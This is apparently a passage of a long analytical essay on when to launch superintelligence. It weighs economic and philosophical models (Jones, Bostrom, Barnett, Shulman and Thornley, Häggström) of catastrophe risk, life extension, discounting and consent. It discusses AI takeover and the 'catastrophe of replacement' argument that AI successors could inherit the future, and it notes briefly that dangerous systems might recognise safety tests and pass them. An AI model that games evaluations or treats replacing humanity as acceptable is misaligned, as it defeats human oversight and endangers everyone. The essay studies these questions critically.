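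*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety research directly. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the company does safety research first and then develops the AI, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

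The company can do this within a year's delay because its computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving much more for safety. The result depends on how much protection the safety research provides. Gan takes the estimate of this protection, like the 75%, from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says nobody has measured it. The 13% loss covers services to customers and leaves out any deaths of patients during the delay, which a model for choosing a launch date, such as Bostrom's, has to count.

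### Spending money to lower the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, though this figure doesn't account for how well the spending works.

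In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only the interests of people now alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Giving modest weight to future generations raises the figure to 29.5%.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that spending at least 1% is justified. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that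 about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has grown since, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach 1%.

Growiec and Prettner get still larger figures. Even with γ at 1, where welfare has no ceiling, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Their planner compares a risky launch with a future of 30% annual growth, so there is a lot to lose.

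Jones accepts a 29% risk in one paper and would spend heavily to remove a 1% risk in the other because the two papers address different questions. In the first, he treats the risk as fixed and considers whether to take it. In the second, he assumes that AI is coming and considers how much to spend on making it safer. Similarly, a patient can reasonably agree to an operation with a 29% chance of death if the alternative is worse, and still pay a great deal for a surgeon who would lower that chance to 28%.

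Better medicine makes reducing extinction risk more valuable. In the first paper's model at γ = 2, removing one percentage point of risk is worth about seven months of life at today's living standards if AI brings only growth, and about nine months if it also halves mortality. An advocate who cites longer lives to justify accepting more risk should therefore also be willing to give up more to reduce it.

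## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Jones's cutoffs apply to a planner who must either launch now or never launch. In his working paper on timing, Bostrom lets the planner choose when to launch. He counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live, and works out how long to wait for AI to become safer.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation will probably die within months. Waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon, but the patient could have a fatal heart attack in any month of waiting. Some writers instead compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which surviving leaves the player no better off than before.

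His simplest model leaves out waiting. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would end ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

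(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the limit would be 33%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

The heart patient in the surgery comparison has months to live, while the average person in the model has 40 years, so the comparison suits people near death better. For the average person, a 97% risk of death is worth taking only if 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40.

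### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk, launching later may be better than launching now. Bostrom's timing model has four inputs:

- m0 is the mortality hazard before launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- m1 is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400.
- p0 is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which that probability decays. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.

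A person who waits t years before launching can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they then gain.

To find the best date, suppose the risk has fallen to p and consider waiting slightly longer. For each extra year of waiting, a person gains that year of life, plus r × p × 1,400 years from the lower risk. They lose m0 × (1 − p) × 1,400 years, because they might die before the launch. Gains and losses are equal when the risk is

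p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

People should launch once the risk is down to p*. The time this takes is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is about 18.6%. The best wait is about 0.7 years if the initial risk is 20%, and about 9.4 years if it is 50%. The risk at launch is about 18.6% in both cases, because p* depends on how fast safety improves and not on the initial risk.

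The table gives more of Bostrom's results, with months converted to years. It corrects one misprint, which a commenter found by recomputing his figures. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
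| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon done, and if it is very slow, most people would die before it made much difference. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

Another commenter worried that people who used this model would never launch, because anyone who reran it a year later would again conclude that they should wait. But if safety work keeps to schedule, the remaining wait shrinks and they eventually launch. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years.

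### What the best wait depends on

The next figures are new calculations, not Bostrom's. They put other benefits into his formula and assume a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years |
| 100 years | 11.5% | 5.2 years |
| 200 years | 15.3% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 0.7 years |
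| 1,400 years, with therapies arriving ten years after launch | 18.5% | 0.75 years |
| Unlimited | 19.2% | 0.4 years |

How long to wait before launching depends heavily on the size of the life extension. At a 20% risk, with 1,400 years to gain, a year of waiting adds about 29.5 expected years through greater safety and loses 28 through deaths before the launch. These nearly cancel, and the extra year lived while waiting adds little. With only 60 years to gain, the figures are about 1.3 and 1.2, so the year lived while waiting is almost half of the total gain. People who expect AI to cure diseases but not ageing should therefore wait much longer than people who expect it to do both.

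A ten-year lag before the therapies arrive hardly changes the answer. The value of a successful launch falls from 1,400 years to about 1,100 because some people die during the lag, but that is still far more than 40. Slow clinical trials are therefore a poor reason to delay a launch if the cures will eventually add centuries of life.

One commenter called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and said that a million or a billion would have made immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but replied that his fuller models would not all favour immediate launch even if people lived for a billion years. In the simple timing model, too, someone with unlimited life who faces a 20% risk should wait about five months, because waiting makes success more likely.

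The mortality hazard is a more questionable assumption. A constant hazard of 1/40 gives the right average of 40 years left, but it also means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. The true figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are decades from death. Using 0.75% in the formula, while keeping the 1,400 years, raises the optimal wait from 0.7 years to about 11. The death rate of these people will rise as they age, and at 1% the wait would be closer to nine years. This correction delays the launch more than most of the extensions in Bostrom's paper do.

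Even with Bostrom's own inputs, a short wait is only slightly better than a much longer one. If the risk starts at 20%, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal 0.7 years adds less than one year to that. A commenter calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years instead of 0.7. By then the risk would be about 6%, and they would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

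### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3% as his middle case. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years and one of 40 for about 18, so the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best wait from 0.7 to 2.6 years for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for a 50% risk falling at the same rate. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

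If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry. With the same discount rate and each year after the launch worth twice as much, someone facing the 20% risk should launch now, and someone facing the 50% risk should wait 6.7 years. However good life after the launch would be, people should still wait if the risk is above about 34%, because they can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch. If the gain in quality is large enough, discounting the future more heavily favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, because waiting postpones the better years.

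Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about length of life. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He uses the same kind of formula as Jones, but applies gamma to discounted, quality-adjusted life-years rather than to consumption, and takes a typical value of 0.26 from studies in health economics. Someone with that value would refuse the coin flip but accept up to about a 40% risk of death to double their remaining years.

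With all three adjustments, the best wait is 1.1 years when the initial risk is 20% and 8.4 years when it is 50%. These are close to the original 0.7 and 9.4 because the adjustments largely offset one another. The risk-aversion value of 0.26 is harder to trust for very long lives, because researchers cannot observe how people who live for centuries feel about losing them. Without discounting, a person with this much risk aversion would still accept a 93% risk in exchange for 1,400 years. Anyone who would refuse must value the later centuries much less than the formula implies.

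### Reaching capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. The "safety windfall" that Bostrom expects once a superintelligent system exists becomes a schedule in a fuller version of the model. In one of its scenarios, the risk falls at these rates:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% |
| Just after it exists | 0.3 years | 70% |
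| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% |
| After that | Indefinite | 2% |

On this schedule, the risk falls by about 23% in the five years before the system is finished and by about 30% in the first 0.3 years with the finished system. The best pause after the system exists is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom then supposes that people could also choose when the system arrives. If the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years compared with building it on schedule and launching immediately. The risk at launch would be about 10.5%. Building it on schedule and then pausing for nine months would lower the risk to about 9.4% but delay the launch by about another four and a half years. Speeding up therefore avoids years of deaths but adds about one percentage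 point of risk. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk today is 80%, the best plan in this scenario is to build the system on schedule and then pause for 2.2 years.

The 70% and 25% figures are assumptions that largely determine the length of the pause. Many of the waits in Bostrom's results are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the times at which one stage ends and a slower one begins. If the rapid progress lasted three years instead of one, longer pauses would be worthwhile. So the model explains why a late pause could be more useful than an early one, but it is not evidence that the pause should last about a year.

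The strategy also requires someone to be able to stop once the system exists. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for precautions, because that needs no new regulator. But a lead of a few months is shorter than the 1.3 years his model often recommends. He suggests that if American and Chinese developers were level, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Without such an agreement, a developer that hurried to build the system might have to launch it at nearly the full 20% risk, compared with about 15.5% under the same assumptions if it had developed the system on schedule and launched without a pause.

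### Safety tests and earlier medical breakthroughs

In the versions so far, people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also considers a developer who thinks seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely when the system is first built. Each time safety work cuts the true risk by another fifth, the developer tests the system. The chance of failing equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone has a 30% chance of failing the test.

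Before any safety work or testing, the developer's average estimate of the risk is 50%. Safety work lowers it to 40% by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass then lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Because the estimate depends on the test results, the developer should choose a policy, such as launching after enough passes, rather than a date.

Testing can make the average launch later or earlier. In one scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, with faster safety progress in the later years, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developer is better off in both cases because it can launch safe systems sooner and delay dangerous ones.

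These gains depend on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones, which might not happen if dangerous systems could recognise a test. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

A medical breakthrough before superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. Suppose people became confident that weaker AI or ordinary research would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting 9.5 years would now (5 + 45 × 0.1), and safety researchers would have 50 years to work. The best launch date would change as soon as people could foresee the breakthrough, because they would already expect to live longer.

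Bostrom considers an extreme case in which mortality drops to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists, before anyone launches it. If that happens today, with a 50% risk and slow progress after the first 1.3 years, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. He thinks mortality is more likely to rise than fall before launch, because near-superintelligent systems could spread biological weapons or provoke wars sooner than medicines could get through trials. If mortality doubled, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about half a year.

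### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would therefore tend to launch earlier than the basic model suggests. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer, but he concludes that this doesn't reverse the result because people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

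An opposing view is that the old have already had their share of life. Bostrom describes one version as a "full cup", in which dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it adds little. Anyone holding this view would want a significantly later launch, since failure would deprive the young of a normal lifespan while success would give the old little of value. Bostrom rejects it partly because illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure, are most of what makes extra years in old age unattractive today. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

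Bostrom's argument that launching early would help the worst off depends on the treatment reaching them in time. With a ten-year lag, most of the terminally ill would die before receiving it, even though the lag hardly affects the average in the model.

In the model, everyone also gets the longer life, an assumption one commenter questioned. If only a tenth of people received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40). Launching now rather than never would raise the average at any risk below about 77%, even though nine people in ten would face the risk and gain nothing. A prioritarian should object to that launch if the poor were the ones left out.

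### How to read the results

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls the launch date, a badly run pause could backfire, and the analysis considers only people now alive, which leaves out much that may matter. In a note above the forum version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who commented on the paper, expected people to ignore these warnings and use a technically correct calculation, with little relevance to policy, to support a vague feeling that acceleration is desirable. Bostrom answered, "That is plausible." He said the same was true of much of his other writing. He added that he had no particular talent for staying on message, and that trying much harder to do so would probably destroy whatever value his work had.

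Another commenter argued that the wording invites this misreading, because Bostrom states flatly that surgery is the appropriate analogy instead of saying what would follow for someone who cared only about people now alive. Bostrom pointed out that his title restricts the paper to "existing people", and defended working out what one moral view implies before combining it with others. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but the commenter has a point about the wording. In the abstract, Bostrom writes that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", which a reader who stopped there would reasonably take as advice.

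The sharpest exchange was about the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter took this literally and argued that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is a good bet, then so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but the commenter thought the original gamble was worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because with the second, the surviving 3% could at least have children and rebuild.

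Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy at any lower risk. The simple model leaves out fairness and risk aversion, which is why he built others. He also thought there might be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random part of humanity differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results were the same. A lottery that kills 97% of people also leaves the survivors far better off than the dead, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

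The first reply is right about what the inequality proves, though the table that reports the 97% limit is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". As the commenter noted, this defense also doesn't cover the later models, where some risk remains at the optimal launch time, and it is often high. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the optimal launch in the basic timing model comes after about nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. In the version with discounting, better lives and risk aversion, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch comes when it reaches about 21%.

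## Whether only people now alive count

Under Bostrom's model, a launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone can be advisable, partly because the model gives no weight to anyone born later. Including later generations can reverse that conclusion even if every estimate about AI and medicine stays the same.

His model takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the expected welfare of the 8.3 billion people now alive. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who ever lives, including people who will exist only if humanity chooses one course over another. On that view, extinction does harm both by killing the living and by preventing later lives.

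Suppose a one-year delay would cut the catastrophe probability from 10% to 9.9%, and a successful launch today would prevent all of the coming year's 62 million deaths. In expectation, the delay loses about 56 million lives and saves about 8 million (0.1% of 8.3 billion), so it is worse for people now alive. But suppose a surviving humanity would have 100 million children a year for the next thousand years, or 100 billion in total, of whom 0.1% is 100 million. If a life that never begins counts as much as a life cut short, the delay saves about 108 million lives and is clearly worthwhile.

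On these figures, the conclusion reverses once humanity can expect about 500 more years. If unborn people get a tenth of the weight, the threshold rises to about 5,000 years, which is still short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

The best-known impersonal argument begins with the lives lost through delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that our supercluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars and that an advanced civilization could support 10^10 people around each, or 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, each second of delay in colonization means more than ten trillion lives lost. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be nearer 10^29 lives a second.

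Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming case for speed. His reason was that a delay loses a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the civilization would last a billion years, or 10^7 centuries, and contain 10^30 lives. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then save an expected 10^28 lives, while a year's delay would lose 10^21, so the reduction would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

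The number of people cancels out, because 1% of a billion years is 10 million years however many people are alive in each. Doubting that anyone will colonize the stars therefore doesn't answer the argument, which depends on how long humanity would last if it survived. Even if it lasted only 10,000 years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a century's delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a forum entry on the phrase, writers now typically use it for the cost of failing to expand rather than the cost of expanding late.

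The 2003 paper also considered the person-affecting view. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, which Bostrom thought comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, they have a strong interest in getting it soon, so he concluded that people who hold this view should emphasize speed. He worked out that idea in detail in his 2026 model. In his note to the forum version, he says that the matching analysis from an impersonal view "might never get done".

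### The claim that AI would inherit the future

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, first objects that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty. That is a good reason to ignore most claims about the distant future. Extinction is an exception, because we can easily predict that an extinct species will have no descendants. Barnett accepts the longtermist argument in the case of an asteroid that would wipe out complex life.

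His main objection is that, unlike an asteroid, machines able to kill everyone would presumably keep running afterwards, and might build a civilization and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", because eight billion people would die but the future would not be empty. If so, the right comparison is between those deaths and the billions of lives that AI might save, as in the person-affecting arithmetic.

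Barnett has also argued that the usual case for delay is not really utilitarian. Utilitarians count welfare equally, whoever has it, so they have no reason to prefer a human civilization to an equally happy one of AIs. He concludes that people who treat AI takeover as the loss of all future value are relying on a preference for the human species. He grants that they could instead argue that AIs would feel nothing or would suffer, but says they seldom offer evidence for either claim.

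Many of them could comfortably accept the charge. Most people are not utilitarians, and wanting humanity to continue is no stranger than wanting one's language or family to continue. But the charge matters to anyone who relies on Bostrom's huge numbers, because those come from counting all welfare impartially.

### Would the successors be as good?

The successor argument assumes that the AIs would be conscious. Barnett thinks that doubting this means treating biological tissue as special without justification. Many philosophers agree that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But even on that view, an AI might not do what consciousness requires. Bostrom once described a future full of technology with nobody to enjoy it as "a Disneyland without children". Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, suggested that AIs might have only brief bursts of experience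 that end with each task, or amount to one enormous mind. Such beings might never build anything like a civilization.

The AIs' lives would also have to go well. An AI that killed everyone to reach some goal might create billions of conscious workers regardless of whether they would suffer. Barnett replies that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since AI lives could turn out much better or much worse than human ones.

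That uncertainty doesn't make the two futures equal in value, though. Suppose the successors have a 50% chance of being conscious, and a conscious AI civilization would be worth half as much as a human one. A takeover would then lose 75% of the future's value instead of all of it, and reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 7.5 million years instead of 10 million. Denkenberger, a commenter on Barnett's essay, argued more generally that the long-term stakes would disappear only if the two futures' values matched to within one part in a billion.

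Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today might only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger also thought an eventual loss was likely, but pointed out that Barnett's answer works only if that loss is certain. If there were a 99% chance that humans would lose control later anyway, one point of risk in the example would still be worth 75,000 years.

The same arithmetic would favour hurrying to replace humans with AI successors if the successors would have slightly better lives. A method that depends so heavily on a guess about the inner lives of machines that nobody has built is hard to trust. But on the impersonal view, the uncertainty is itself a reason to wait. Spending a century finding out whether AIs can be conscious would use up a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, while nobody could reverse extinction if the answer turned out badly.

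The remaining assumption is that replacing humanity with AIs would not be a further wrong. Barnett compares it to the way each generation dies and a new one takes over. But new generations don't usually kill the old ones. Other participants in the debate added that people share genes, culture and obligations with the next generation, and can expect it to care about much of what they care about. Barnett replied that AIs will learn from human data too. That is true, but an AI that exterminated humanity would evidently not have learned to value human lives.

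Barnett also offers a thought experiment. In one future, everyone enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and conscious aliens then take over the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first future. They probably would, but that future also gives people now alive far better lives, so the choice shows only that there is a limit to what they would sacrifice for the survival of the species. A fairer test would give people now alive the same hundred years in both futures and vary only whether aliens or humans replaced them.

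Some AI catastrophes would leave no successors. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, gave the example of someone using AI to make a biological weapon before machines can maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop too.

### Why "people now alive" is an unstable group

Counting only people now alive leaves out children who will be born before an AI is launched. About 130 million children are born each year, so if a launch ten years from now killed everyone, more than a billion of the dead would be children who don't exist today. A person might think that a child who is never conceived loses nothing, but it is much harder to think that killing a nine-year-old doesn't matter because somebody chose the launch date before the child was born.

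Bostrom's 2003 version of the view included people who will come to exist, but he explained why they don't affect the comparison in practice. Any choice that greatly affects the future also changes which couples have children and when, so different people are born. Those people can't be worse off than under the other choice, because they would never have existed under it. This reasoning excludes later generations from a comparison of launch dates made today, but it doesn't justify ignoring those children once they are born.

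The best launch date therefore shifts as the population changes. If the probability of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, and today's people have a death rate of 1% a year by the time they have aged, Bostrom's timing formula implies that they should launch when the risk reaches about 8%. But births will have kept the world's overall death rate nearer 0.75%, which lowers the best threshold for everyone alive at that point to about 6%. The launch date that was best for today's people would be almost three years too early for that larger group.

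A similar problem arises if the gamble repeats. A society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year, because each year's benefits were worth it to the living, would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century (1 − 0.99^100). Defenders can answer that no comparable gamble would follow a successful launch of superintelligence. If so, the objection weakens the view as a general rule for governments more than it weakens this one use of it.

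People now alive also care about more than their own lifespans. In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom does consider family ties, but argues that they roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. That works for living relatives but not for descendants who are not yet born, since nobody can hurry to save an ancestor who is already dead.

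How much people say they care about humanity's survival depends on how researchers ask. A 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked whether extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Without prompting, 23% said yes. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Barnett stresses the unprompted answer, along with falling birth rates and how little people save or vote for the distant future. But a fairly weak concern is enough to change the best launch date. In Bostrom's basic model, giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy allows a wait of 11 years instead of less than one.

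### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments can justify a good deal of caution without settling whether only people now alive count. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method US agencies use for road safety to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They propose a ten-year programme of pandemic detection, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

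Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

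The weak point is the figure of 0.1, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley consider it cautious and think 0.5 more likely. If the true figure were below about 0.06, the programme would fail the test on their most conservative assumptions but still pass easily with the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid arguing from future generations. If the loss of those generations were overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would remove a government that did this. They think cost-benefit analysis would capture most of the safety gains, because the best measures would pass it and further ones add less and less. Where citizens do care about the distant future, governments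 can count what they are willing to pay. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges in which survivors could rebuild.

All this supports spending on safety, which delays no cures, so an advocate of rapid development could accept it. It doesn't show that a pause would pass the same test. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would have saved a tenth of them, 300,000 more would die because of a one-year pause, and the pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points to make up for those deaths. Shulman and Thornley themselves list missed cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation.

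### Which arguments for speed survive

The medical case for speed holds if only people now alive count, subject to the earlier estimates of how much AI would lengthen lives and how fast safety would improve. If everyone who might live counts equally, the patients lost to a delay still matter, but they cannot outweigh even a small lasting reduction in existential risk, so an advocate of speed needs a different argument.

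One is that waiting is dangerous in itself. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against the existential risks humanity faces while it waits, and finds that an AI risk of a few percent could easily be "a rational gamble for humanity". The figures below are new calculations based on that trade-off. They assume that the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that a successful launch ends the other dangers.

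| Yearly existential risk from other causes | AI risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

An impersonal case for launching within a few years therefore holds only if other risks are very high or safety research has nearly stopped making progress. Curing disease sooner adds almost nothing to that case.

The other argument is that a pause might never end, which matters far more on the impersonal view than how long the pause lasts. If humanity needs superintelligence to survive for long or to flourish fully, giving it up forever could be an existential catastrophe too. This is why Jones's most patient planner, who also counts future births, would accept a risk of up to 91% when the only alternative was never to launch. A pause that cut the AI risk from 10% to 8% could therefore do more harm than good if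 it had a 3% chance of becoming permanent.

People who are unsure which view is right can give weight to more than one. Bostrom says the person-affecting view might be one "caucus" in a moral parliament, where several views share influence over a decision. Such a parliament could agree to wait while safety was improving quickly, and to launch once further waiting would greatly harm people now alive and make the future only slightly safer.

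## Consent, and causing deaths versus failing to prevent them

Even if a launch is worth the risk, it doesn't follow that developers may impose that risk on everyone else. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however promising the operation. Bostrom compares a launch to surgery without addressing this requirement, and Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper says "not a word about consent".

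### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi carrying you and two members of your family towards a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The taxi passengers know the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for an AI release. Altman's decision could also do far more good and far more harm than the driver's. Finally, the driver asks the passengers first, unlike Altman. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason than the driver to hold back.

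The difference in benefits could point the other way, because a cure for cancer is worth far more than arriving five minutes earlier. A 1% chance of death shortens the life of a person with 40 years left by about five months in expectation, so the jump would be foolish even if everyone agreed to it. The example can test whether consent matters only if the gamble is worth taking. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and arriving five minutes earlier would raise their chance of survival by ten percentage points. The jump would then save 0.1 lives in expectation and lose about 0.04 (1% of four people). Most people would still expect the driver to ask, and would blame him if he jumped while the other passengers shouted at him to stop. They might also think badly of passengers who refused. Consent seems to matter separately from the number of expected deaths, but that doesn't make every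 refusal right.

### How much agreement would be enough

Häggström concedes that the medical rule that each patient can refuse doesn't transfer well to large engineering projects. If everyone affected had a veto, one person could stop almost anything, but without one, some people would face a risk they had rejected. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay, he suggests that developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

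People differ in how much risk they would accept. Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction probability a person would tolerate for the sake of continued AI development their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2%, partly because he hoped AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who borrows the term, doesn't give a figure but says his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that expected values can settle cases with such tiny probabilities.

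If everyone had such a limit, the voting rule would determine whose limit counted. A universal veto would leave the decision to the most cautious person on Earth. A simple majority would make the median person's limit the standard, and a two-thirds majority would set a stricter one. Without a vote, the limit is whatever the developer will tolerate. Häggström also warns against applying the limit to one model at a time. If companies took a 2% risk of extinction with each release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (1 − 0.98^35 = 51%). Voters would therefore have to agree on a limit for the total risk across all releases.

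A world majority would be hard to get. Most of the leading companies are American, but the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so even a unanimous American vote would fall far short. The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, is a precedent for going ahead without asking. Some of the physicists involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and a report on the question dated 1946 still called further work "highly desirable".

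### Decker's reply

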